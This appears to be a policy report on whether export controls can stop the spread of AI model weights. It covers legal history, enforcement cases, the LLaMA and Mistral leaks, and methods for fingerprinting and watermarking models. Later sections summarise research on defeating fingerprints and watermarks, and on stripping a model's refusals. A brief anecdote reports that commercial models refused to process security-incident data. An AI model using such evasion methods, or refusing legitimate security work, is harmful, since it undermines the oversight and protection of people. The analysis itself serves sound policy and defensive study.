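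The case of Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit, is closer to PGP. In May 2013 it posted the blueprints for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. Within days the State Department warned the group that export rules might cover the files, and the group took them down. By then, Huang reports, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and some had reposted them elsewhere. The files were still available even though the government had identified the publisher and obtained its compliance faster than it could have hoped to with PGP.

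Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015. It failed to get a preliminary order, but in 2018 the State Department agreed in a settlement to let the group publish. Twenty-one state attorneys general went to court to block the settlement, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the release of the files. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, and that the state's legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers.

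### Free speech and model weights

A federal appeals court ruled in the dispute over New Jersey's law in February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, described the ruling as breaking new ground on constitutional protection for computer code. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that Defense Distributed had not presented enough facts to show that its own files were expressive. In April the court refused to rehear the case, according to Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected without further proof that it is expressive.

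A publisher of model weights might find that harder to prove. Rozenshtein points out that programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, whereas even a skilled engineer cannot understand a model by reading billions of numbers. The main use of weights is to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein also argues that an object isn't speech just because it conveys information about itself, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

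Rozenshtein does allow for exceptions, such as someone who publishes weights as a protest against AI regulation. Even then, the government could restrict publication if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and went no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly treats AI systems as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech itself. Another Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". If so, courts would apply their strictest test to a law restricting them.

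*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled and argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. The faults that Fletcher found in the encryption rules suggest that these protections would include clear criteria for refusing a licence, limits on officials' discretion, and prompt decisions that an applicant can challenge in court. They would slow enforcers down and require them to give reasons, but they would also make a court less likely to strike down the whole system. BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, and using that power to stop a publication would be hard to reconcile with such protections.

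The constitutional question would become urgent only if BIS stopped exempting open weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the exemption for published software reflects First Amendment values.

Free speech would be a much weaker defence for someone who moved closed weights in secret. Diffie and Landau describe a widely accepted convention that information with sufficiently limited circulation, such as an aircraft's maintenance manual, is more like part of the product than a publication. Closed weights fit that description well. A thief could not plausibly claim to be publishing them, and a developer that privately sold a copy to a foreign customer would have a much weaker claim than Bernstein, who wanted to share scientific work with everyone.

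### How far the comparison holds

The comparison works best for open weights. No later rule could have recalled PGP or the Liberator. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Both encryption software and open models have also been available from foreign developers. In 2001 Weeraman, who lived in Sri Lanka, ordered a copy of the operating system OpenBSD and received a T-shirt printed with its code for the Blowfish encryption method. A programmer in Germany had written that code, so American law did not restrict it. Chinese developers now offer open models that American law does not control either.

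Some advocates use this history to argue that openness improves security. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* describes how the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model. The commercial models the company tried first refused to process the attack data, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. This is a reason not to restrict open weights, but it has no bearing on whether a government could enforce restrictions.

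The comparison is much weaker for closed weights. Encryption spread because people copied existing programs and wrote new ones from published ideas. DES was a public standard, academics had published the principles of public-key cryptography, and a single programmer combined such techniques in PGP. Even if the government had stopped every copy of PGP, somebody abroad could have written an equivalent. But a rival who understands how a leading AI model works still needs the money and chips to train one.

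The files also differ in size and in the hardware they need. PGP ran on ordinary computers and could be printed in a book. A one-terabyte model would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. It would also need specialised hardware to run at a useful speed, so a casual recipient could do far less with it than with PGP.

These differences make closed weights easier to control than encryption software was, but also more attractive to steal. Foreign governments didn't need to steal Zimmermann's program because they could download it or write their own.

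## Policing exports of technical data

Closed weights are more like the blueprints, research data and design software that companies and laboratories keep private than like PGP. These can also leave a country by email or download, and a foreign student can read them without anything leaving the building. The US government still punishes such transfers. Its cases against a professor, a 3D-printing company and a maker of chip-design tools give some idea of what it can detect and how long that takes.

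### A professor's research data

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, co-owned a company that won a US Air Force contract in 2004 to develop plasma actuators for controlling unmanned military aircraft. Courthouse News reports that Roth shared restricted information with two graduate assistants, one from China and one from Iran, and took project data to China.

The transfers took place between 2004 and 2006. Prosecutors indicted Roth in May 2008, and a jury convicted him that September on 18 counts of conspiracy, fraud and violating the Arms Export Control Act, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Professor Guilty of Passing Sensitive UAV Data*. Four agencies investigated the case, including the FBI and the Commerce Department's export enforcement office, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control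 Act violator*. In July 2009 a judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison.

Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets* describes Roth's prosecution as the first time the government had used the act against sharing restricted data, rather than hardware, with foreigners at a university. The students could read the data in Tennessee, so a customs officer could have intercepted only what Roth carried to China. Proof of the students' access had to come from people and documents inside the project.

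Roth testified that he did not believe he had broken the law. He argued on appeal that his ignorance of the law should clear him, but the court rejected that argument. Defendants will raise it again, because a criminal conviction for an export violation requires proof that the defendant acted willfully, and a shared file doesn't show whether the sender meant to break the law.

### Emailed designs and a mirrored server

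3D Systems, a South Carolina company, owned a business called Quickparts that made parts to order. Customers uploaded or emailed their designs, and Quickparts staff in the United States forwarded them to an office in Guangzhou, which helped get quotes from Chinese suppliers. BIS's *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation* lists six unlicensed exports, made by email between October 2015 and February 2018, of designs and specifications for spacecraft or military electronics.

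Four more violations came from the automatic copying of email. In December 2014 the company had switched on a server in Germany that mirrored its American email server, so every design in a Quickparts employee's inbox was soon in Germany as well. BIS treated this as unlicensed export. It also charged the company with failing to keep contracts and other records, and with making eight unlicensed shipments of metal powder to China.

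In November 2015, a customer warned Quickparts about possible violations and said it had reported them to the government. A BIS agent first spoke to 3D Systems about the report almost 17 months later, in April 2017, and BIS sent a warning letter the next day. The last of the charged emails went to China ten months after that letter. The company filed its own disclosures only after BIS had sent it subpoenas.

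The case ended in February 2023, eight years after the first violation BIS charged. 3D Systems agreed to pay BIS about $2.8 million. The company also reached a $20 million settlement with the State Department over alleged violations of the arms export rules going back to 2012 (*U.S. Department of State Concludes $20,000,000 Settlement of Alleged Export Violations*, 2023), and the Justice Department (2023) obtained at least another $2.27 million. BIS also made the company hire an outside consultant for two audits and imposed a three-year export ban that would take effect only if the company broke the terms or the law again.

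### Chip-design tools for a military university

Cadence, of San Jose, sells hardware and software for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. The university had used American components in supercomputers that BIS believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day.

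Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university for five more years under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* counts 56 illegal exports worth about $45.3 million. According to figures in BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, about $13.4 million of this was software and design technology, and the rest was equipment sold or lent. University staff downloaded some of the software themselves from Cadence's portals.

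Many employees saw signs of who the customer was. Its address did not exist, but was about one letter off from an address on the university's campus, where Cadence's technicians installed equipment. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2020 a credit manager could find no trace of the customer in English. Cadence had asked the customer in January 2019 for a letter confirming that the deals involved no prohibited user, and the sales continued for another 20 months. Under the AI diffusion rule, cloud providers were to ask their customers much the same question.

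Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers prompted them to look more closely. They stopped the sales, but Cadence then let the customer's contracts pass to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with the customer, and kept transferring software and technology to Phytium until February 2021.

Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025, nearly ten years after the first export in the charges. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company's penalties totaled more than $140 million after each agency credited what the company paid the other. Cadence had not reported itself and got only partial credit for cooperating, so prosecutors took 20 percent off the maximum fine. The company also had to carry out two internal audits. Paul, Weiss' *U.S.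 Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement* adds that it accepted three years' probation and a duty to report further violations.

### How ordinary policing works

Exporters do most of the policing themselves. A company's compliance staff work out which of its products need a licence, check customers against the government's lists and stop suspicious sales. The law requires exporters to keep records. Without them, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct who emailed what to whom. A licence may set conditions on how the buyer uses the item that both sides must follow. Companies that find a violation can report it in the hope of a lighter penalty, and those that settle a case often have to undergo audits.

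BIS also carries out its own end-use checks. Some take place before a shipment, to establish that the buyer is genuine. In others, an official visits the buyer after the shipment to see whether the goods or technology are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as intended. The result is favourable, unfavourable or, if the buyer would not cooperate, for instance, "unverified". An unfavourable or unverified result should put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also lead to an investigation.

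In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. These checks work better for goods than for files, because an inspector who finds a model on the right server can't tell whether anyone has copied it. BIS also chooses what to check partly from shipping records, which an emailed file doesn't produce.

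Even for goods, checks are sparse. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks on nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. That ratio somewhat understates the scrutiny, since the total covers every export and BIS aims its checks at the riskiest. More worrying, 99 of the 642 checks that BIS selected over five years were still open in its system, and officials had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases, staff had failed to add Chinese companies with bad results to the watch list. Managers didn't know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because the software could not send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and plans to replace its systems.

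### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement arm had 299 posts, 25 of them abroad, and $122 million in fiscal 2026. Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee that this was far too little and that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The administration has asked Congress for 669 posts, 65 of them abroad, and $301 million. It wants to raise the budget for BIS as a whole from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

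BIS has already added enforcement posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2025 that BIS's funded posts had risen from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reported that enforcement gained 76 posts over that period and licensing gained one. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The Commerce Department agreed that it should address this, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. In May 2026 it had no progress to report.

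Funded posts may be vacant. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many people had left BIS since January 2025, noting that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. She also complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and took an average of 62 days to process a licence application, compared with 38 in 2023. BIS replies in its annual report that 62 days is well within the legal limit of 90 and close to the 2024 average of 60.

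These complaints matter for enforcement because compliance staff depend on BIS. Cadence's export control officer could warn colleagues on the first day only because BIS had named the university. BIS did not list the alias, Central South CAD Center, until June 2022, almost two years after Cadence's lawyers had cut it off. A company that waits months for permission while a less careful competitor makes the sale also has less reason to ask next time.

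### How much goes unseen

Critics can argue that the known cases are a small share of illegal transfers, and that nobody knows how small. The three cases fit that view. A customer's report exposed one, and Cadence's own lawyers uncovered another. Otherwise, the government might have learned of those transfers much later or not at all. The lawyers looked harder because the rules had changed, not because anyone had noticed the missing licences.

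BIS's enforcement totals are not much help in estimating the share. BIS reports that in fiscal 2025 its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies, and that it completed 53 civil cases and sent 455 warning letters. But its export agents also work on guns, drugs and money laundering. One of the first ten convictions listed in the annual report involved technical data. In that case, Yuksel Senbol's offences included giving a foreign national data related to Air Force technology. The others involved things such as firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232, measures with no real equivalent for email.

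Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which Kessler presents as a sign of much stronger enforcement. Cadence accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. One large case can greatly raise the annual total even if a typical offender is no more likely to be caught.

None of this proves that violations are common, since there would also be few prosecutions if nearly everyone obeyed the rules. To find out how common violations are, BIS would have to check a random sample of exporters, much as a tax authority can audit random returns to estimate tax evasion. It focuses on high-risk shipments instead. That is a sensible way to catch offenders with few staff, but it can't show how often ordinary exporters break the rules.

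The government's auditors have reached less sweeping conclusions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases of controlled technology and software to China. GAO has separately urged the Commerce Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to use their information better when deciding which universities to approach about export rules, according to the CITI Program's *GAO Report on How Enforcement Agencies Are Assessing Risk*. Both findings suggest that BIS could catch more, but neither measures how much it misses.

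### Firms with something to lose

Defenders of the controls can answer that the rules are mainly meant to bind companies with factories, shareholders and American bank accounts, not to catch smugglers. On this view, such companies would mostly prefer to obey, and they can comply without border inspections as long as breaking the law is sometimes expensive.

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not required American companies to get a licence before releasing certain advanced chip technology to Chinese nationals working in the United States. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, officials reasoned partly that companies already had an incentive to guard the technology, because an unauthorised release could threaten their survival and lead to prosecution. The Commerce Department's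 inspector general did not object to the exemption itself, but warned in a 2023 alert, *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)*, that it could pose a significant risk.

The Cadence case partly supports the defenders. The compliance department sent out the right warning on the first day, and the legal department ended the sales once it understood them. The final bill was about three times the value of the exports. A company that could keep that whole value as profit would have been deterred only if it expected at least a one-in-three chance of being caught. With a profit margin of 30 percent, a chance of one in ten would have been enough. Few companies calculate this precisely, but even a modest risk can deter when the penalty is this large. Smaller penalties deter less. Kessler says that before 2025 too many companies regarded export controls as a cost of doing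 business.

But the people in a company do not all have the same interests. Cadence's Chinese sales staff earned commissions on the forbidden sales and hid the customer's identity from the people whose job was to stop them. Executives elsewhere at Cadence saw enough to be suspicious but kept approving the deals. Roth, not his university, chose to show the data to the students. And 3D Systems exported designs to Germany through a decision about email servers, which the threat of punishment could have prevented only if somebody had thought to ask the compliance staff.

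Companies that follow export rules may also sell to companies that don't. A Senate investigation in 2024 found that BIS lacked the money to do its job and relied on companies to comply voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. The same investigators had found that exports by four large American chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia, where front companies bought chips for Russia, nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. Texas Instruments, one of the companies under scrutiny, told Fortune (2024) that any of its chips reaching Russia got there illicitly. That may well be true, but it means that a manufacturer's good intentions don't stop buyers from reselling its chips.

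### What carries over to weights

The defenders' argument is stronger for closed weights than for chips. A chipmaker has to hand over its product to earn anything, but an AI developer can sell hosted access and keep the weights, so no customer needs to hold a copy that it could pass on. A leak also hurts the developer, because a rival with the weights could compete with the model the developer paid to train. Unlike Cadence, which earned revenue from its exports, a developer earns nothing when its model is stolen, although a secret sale would bring in revenue.

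It also helps that only a few companies hold the weights of leading American models, whereas BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 from exporters of every sort. Assigning five investigators to each of six companies would take up a tenth of BIS's present enforcement posts. The investigators would need unusual skills, and BIS is already asking for 38 more engineers and technical experts to support its casework. With that expertise, BIS could examine access records before anything went wrong instead of waiting for a customer to complain. The host-security conditions in the diffusion rule would have required many of these records.

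The three cases also suggest what such investigators should look for. A cloud system that automatically backs up weights to a data centre abroad would repeat 3D Systems' mistake on a much larger scale. An overseas sales office trying to keep a big customer happy would have the same motives as Cadence's. Giving a foreign researcher access to the weights might count as an export even if the files never left the country, as in Roth's laboratory.

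Between 2016 and 2021, gaps in Cadence's systems let three companies on the Entity List, including the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, keep downloading its software. BIS counted these downloads as violations, but Cadence had stopped issuing licence keys to the three companies, so they could not unlock most of what they had downloaded. Encryption can protect stored weights in a similar way, because a thief who takes the encrypted file without the key cannot run the model. It gives less protection while the model is in use, because the computer then needs the weights in readable form.

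Cutting off a recipient is less effective for model weights than it was for Cadence's tools. Cadence sent its tools in 56 transactions over five years, and some of the hardware needed technicians on site, so ending the relationship in 2020, though late, still denied the university further equipment and help. Weights can be sent in a single transfer, and the recipient needs no technician from the developer. Cutting off the recipient after that only denies it the next model.

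Discovering a leak of weights years later would do little to contain it. The government took nearly 17 months just to approach 3D Systems about a tip describing the problem. In that time, the recipient of a leaked model could have used it for most of its useful life or passed it to others. Punishment would not recover the model, but it would still warn other companies and employees, and prosecutors could add trade-secret charges against a thief.

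The threat of punishment also deters only people whom American authorities can reach. Roth lived in Tennessee, and the two companies had headquarters, bank accounts and export privileges to lose. In the Cadence case, the university's own staff downloaded controlled software, but Cadence paid the penalty. A foreign intelligence service that copied weights would have even less to fear, so the government would have to put pressure on the company that lost them. Like the hosts under the diffusion rule, that company would have a reason to keep quiet about a breach. BIS would therefore need to treat prompt disclosure much more leniently than a concealed leak, because a delay of hours or days might make the copying impossible to stop.

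## The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta's weights leaked publicly in March 2023, and those of the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. The leaks show how fast copies spread and how much an investigator could learn about their source. But no export control covered the files in either case, so the leaks can't show whether the threat of prosecution would have deterred anyone.

### Meta's download link

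On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-profit groups. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and Meta decided on each application separately. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the models on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central server. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched.

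Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, published the most detailed account of how the models spread. Presser started the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the still-working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser used the link to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, was experimenting with them within about half an hour, and told everyone else about it.

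Meta disabled the link within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare and changed a download script to point to it. Most storage companies charge for each gigabyte users download, which would have cost Presser thousands of dollars for a popular model, but Cloudflare's service did not.

Meta then turned to copyright law. In a notice dated 20 March, it asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove Presser's repository (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, made up of Presser's and other users' copies of it. But 17 days had passed since the leak, and the repository was mainly used to direct people's computers to the model. The torrent had no host to receive a notice. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the chief executive of Hugging Face,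 the main site for sharing models, also cautioned users against uploading the weights.

Meta could probably have identified the leaker. Presser assumed that it had generated a separate link for each approved applicant, in which case it could check whose link was in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. But Meta wouldn't discuss the leak's origin with The Verge and said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". As far as is publicly known, it never named or punished anyone.

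US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the copies. They called the safeguards "seemingly minimal" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it (CyberScoop, *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*).

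Developers soon built on LLaMA. The senators mention Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that the university withdrew shortly after its release because it gave false and troubling answers. By early 2025 there were at least 100,000 models based on Meta's Llama series, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. That number is weak evidence of the leak's effect, because Meta published later versions openly and developers could build on those instead.

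LLaMA would also have fallen far below the 2025 AI diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule's formula, that took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/180 of the threshold.

### Mistral's watermarked model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. People noticed that it took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models and did very well on standard tests. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately.

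Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The employee had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's openly published Llama 2. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had identified the customer. It may have, but Mistral had only a few early customers and could have found the right one by asking around.

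Mistral made no visible effort to get the files back. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove them. Mensch left a note on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The page was still up in March 2025. As with LLaMA, there is no public sign that anyone was punished, though the customer may have dealt with its employee privately.

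Other people's versions have lasted longer. One user converted the most detailed of the leaked files back into the format developers normally use for further training, and the hosting company Featherless still offered the result, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, in June 2026. Another user combined it with a second model to make a larger one. That model's Hugging Face page, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, was online in August 2026 and listed the "leaked model" among its components.

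Mistral and Meta had limited reasons to fight the leaks. Mistral had lost an old model and gained publicity. Meta had intended to share LLaMA widely, and *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would continue its open approach to research. A government that regarded the weights as a weapon would have tried harder and could have threatened people with prison, but it would still have had no way to delete the copies on thousands of private computers.

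### How long copying takes

A model file's size is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. LLaMA's four versions have about 118 billion parameters in total, and Meta stored each parameter in two bytes, so the files should total about 236 gigabytes. gHacks' *Brace for impact* gives the download size as 219 GB. The two figures agree if gHacks used the larger gigabyte of 2^30 bytes, as many computers do.

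A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte (eight bits), takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can move it in about 13 minutes, while a good home connection of 100 megabits a second needs about 22 hours.

Quantization shortens these times by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, which takes fewer bits to store. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Going from eight bits to four would halve the file, but in practice the saving is a little smaller, because most methods store an extra scaling number for each small group of weights and keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The leaked Mistral model would have been about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the 4-bit version should have been 35. The uploader, miqudev, offered it in *miqu-1-70b* at 41.4 gigabytes,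 along with a 2-bit version at 25.5 and a 5-bit version at 48.8.

The table also includes DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), which has 671 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) has about a trillion, so the two bottom rows give its approximate size.

| Model | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Mistral model, 5-bit | 48.8 GB | 39 seconds | 1 hour |
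| LLaMA, all four versions | 236 GB | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| DeepSeek R1, one byte per parameter | 671 GB | 9 minutes | 15 hours |
| A trillion parameters, 4-bit | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| A trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed. At more than 16 hours for LLaMA, Presser's torrent ran at about 4 megabytes a second at best, a third of what the home connection in the table could carry. The delay didn't protect the weights, because nobody was in a position to stop the download.

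The critics are therefore right that weights are easy to copy, at least after the first copy gets out. The files' large size can help prevent a leak only while they are on servers whose owner can limit outgoing data.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

An investigator who finds a suspicious model can look for a fingerprint, a natural trait that shows which model it was derived from. Identifying the leaker usually requires a watermark that the developer put in beforehand and made different for each recipient. Much of the technical literature uses "fingerprint" for both.

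*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applied a fingerprint test to the leaked Mistral model. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately are unlikely to arrange their internal units in the same order. A model made by retraining another keeps much of the original's arrangement. The test measures how well two sets of weights line up and calculates how likely such a good match would be if the models were unrelated. For the leaked model and Llama 2, the probability was about 2.2 × 10^-308, close to the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Meta trained Llama 3.1 from scratch with the same number of parameters as Llama 2, and the probability for that pair was 0.57.

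This confirmed, from the weights alone, what Mensch had said about the model's origin. Measuring how much the weights differ would have been less reliable, because CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differs from Llama 2 more than some unrelated models do.

Fingerprints also survive most changes that users ordinarily make. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identified models by the internal pattern that leads them to refuse harmful requests. It compared 7 original models with 76 that other people had derived from them. Quantized copies stayed closest to the original, followed by those with small add-on modules, those with further training and those merged with another model. However, these were the most popular derivatives on Hugging Face, and their makers had little reason to disguise them. A thief would have a reason, and might remove the model's refusals early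 on even without meaning to disguise it.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which needs only the model file. It computes a fingerprint from one type of weight matrix without running the model. The paper leaves several problems for further study, including larger models, merged models, deliberate attempts to disguise a model, and the chance that two unrelated models in a large register will have similar fingerprints.

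A court would also worry about false accusations. Some methods calculate the fingerprint from the weights and an input text, so a dishonest accuser can choose text that makes unrelated models look similar. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates this against an earlier method called HuRef. By trying many inputs and keeping the highest score, its attack raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent without changing either model. *SELF* proposes using the weights alone, so the accuser has no text to choose.

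### Tracing a leaker

The simplest watermark for weights works because different files can hold the same model. If a developer shuffles the units in one layer and reorders the connections to the next layer to match, the model gives exactly the same answers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes how a developer can give each client a differently arranged copy and later check which arrangement has leaked. This requires no training and doesn't reduce the model's quality, but a leaker who knows about the watermark can remove it by shuffling the units again. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a watermark based on quantities that don't change when the units are shuffled.

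Other watermarks rely on a secret prompt. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to that prompt, then sends it to a suspicious model to see whether the answer matches. An investigator can do this by querying the model, without access to its file. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, designed such a system for organisations that train a model jointly and each hold a copy. Every copy gets a different mark. They report that the system identified the right copy nearly 100 percent of the time, that the marks withstood further training, quantization and the removal of some weights, and that the model usually lost no more than 1 or 2 percent on its main tasks.

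A developer could use the same idea for foreign data centres. If it sent each one a differently marked copy and one of the copies turned up on 4chan, it would know which data centre that copy came from. It couldn't tell from the mark whether an employee had leaked the file or a hacker had stolen it. To find that out, investigators would need access logs and staff lists like those the diffusion rule required.

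How well a watermark survives further training depends heavily on its design. *EverTracer* (2025) trained marked models further on three datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. One older kind of mark, HashChain, almost disappeared, while *EverTracer*'s own mostly remained. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) retrained ten marked copies of each model it tested. Nearly all the copies with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their marks, while those with half a billion did slightly worse. With only ten copies of each model, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of about one in four. The models are also very small by current standards.

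Merging a marked model with an unmarked version of the same model does more damage. *FPEdit* (2025) found that most marks fade as the unmarked share grows. Another weakness is that many secret prompts look like gibberish, so whoever runs a stolen model could set it to ignore them. *FPEdit* uses prompts that read like ordinary questions, and none of the four unmarked models it tested gave the secret answer by accident.

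Error rates matter most in a wide search. *EverTracer* measures its success at a setting that wrongly flags 5 percent of unrelated models. Checking 10,000 unrelated models on a public site at that setting would produce about 500 false alarms. That may be acceptable for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would not be proof. A test with odds like those for the leaked Mistral model would be far more convincing in court, although it requires the model file.

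All these results assume a leaker who is not trying very hard. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) designed attacks against specific fingerprinting methods and defeated most of them almost every time, with little loss of model quality.

Tracing therefore works better against careless insiders than the critics suggest, but probably works poorly against a skilled intelligence service. LLaMA's leaker included a personal download link in the torrent, which suggests that some leakers will be very careless. Warning employees and customers that every copy is marked could deter those who would otherwise expect to remain anonymous.

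Every method also requires the investigator to have either the suspicious file or a way to question the model, and a foreign ministry running a stolen copy on its own network would offer neither. Even a perfect identification wouldn't bring the copies back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, states that nobody can recall weights after their release.

### Could a government ban published weights?

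The same problem came up in the summer of 2026, when American officials considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and it released the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

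Many people thought a ban was impossible. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. Peng is right about the speed for anyone with a data-centre connection, but a home user would need a day or so.

MacCarthy opposes banning open models in general but wants the government to be able to outlaw dangerous ones that fail a safety review. On this view, a ban need not be perfect, since governments also ban guns and pirated films even though some people disobey. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push the models underground, where ordinary businesses would not want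 to look for them. MacCarthy thinks the real difficulty is hosts and users abroad, and would address it through cooperation with China.

The two leaks partly support MacCarthy. GitHub removed 403 repositories after a single notice, and the Mistral model stayed on Hugging Face when the company didn't ask for its removal. A government could probably make a banned model rare among American companies. But MacCarthy is wrong to suggest that bad actors would have to use a platform like GitHub or Hugging Face, because LLaMA spread by torrent. MacCarthy's argument is stronger for cloud servers, since the largest models need more hardware than most people own.

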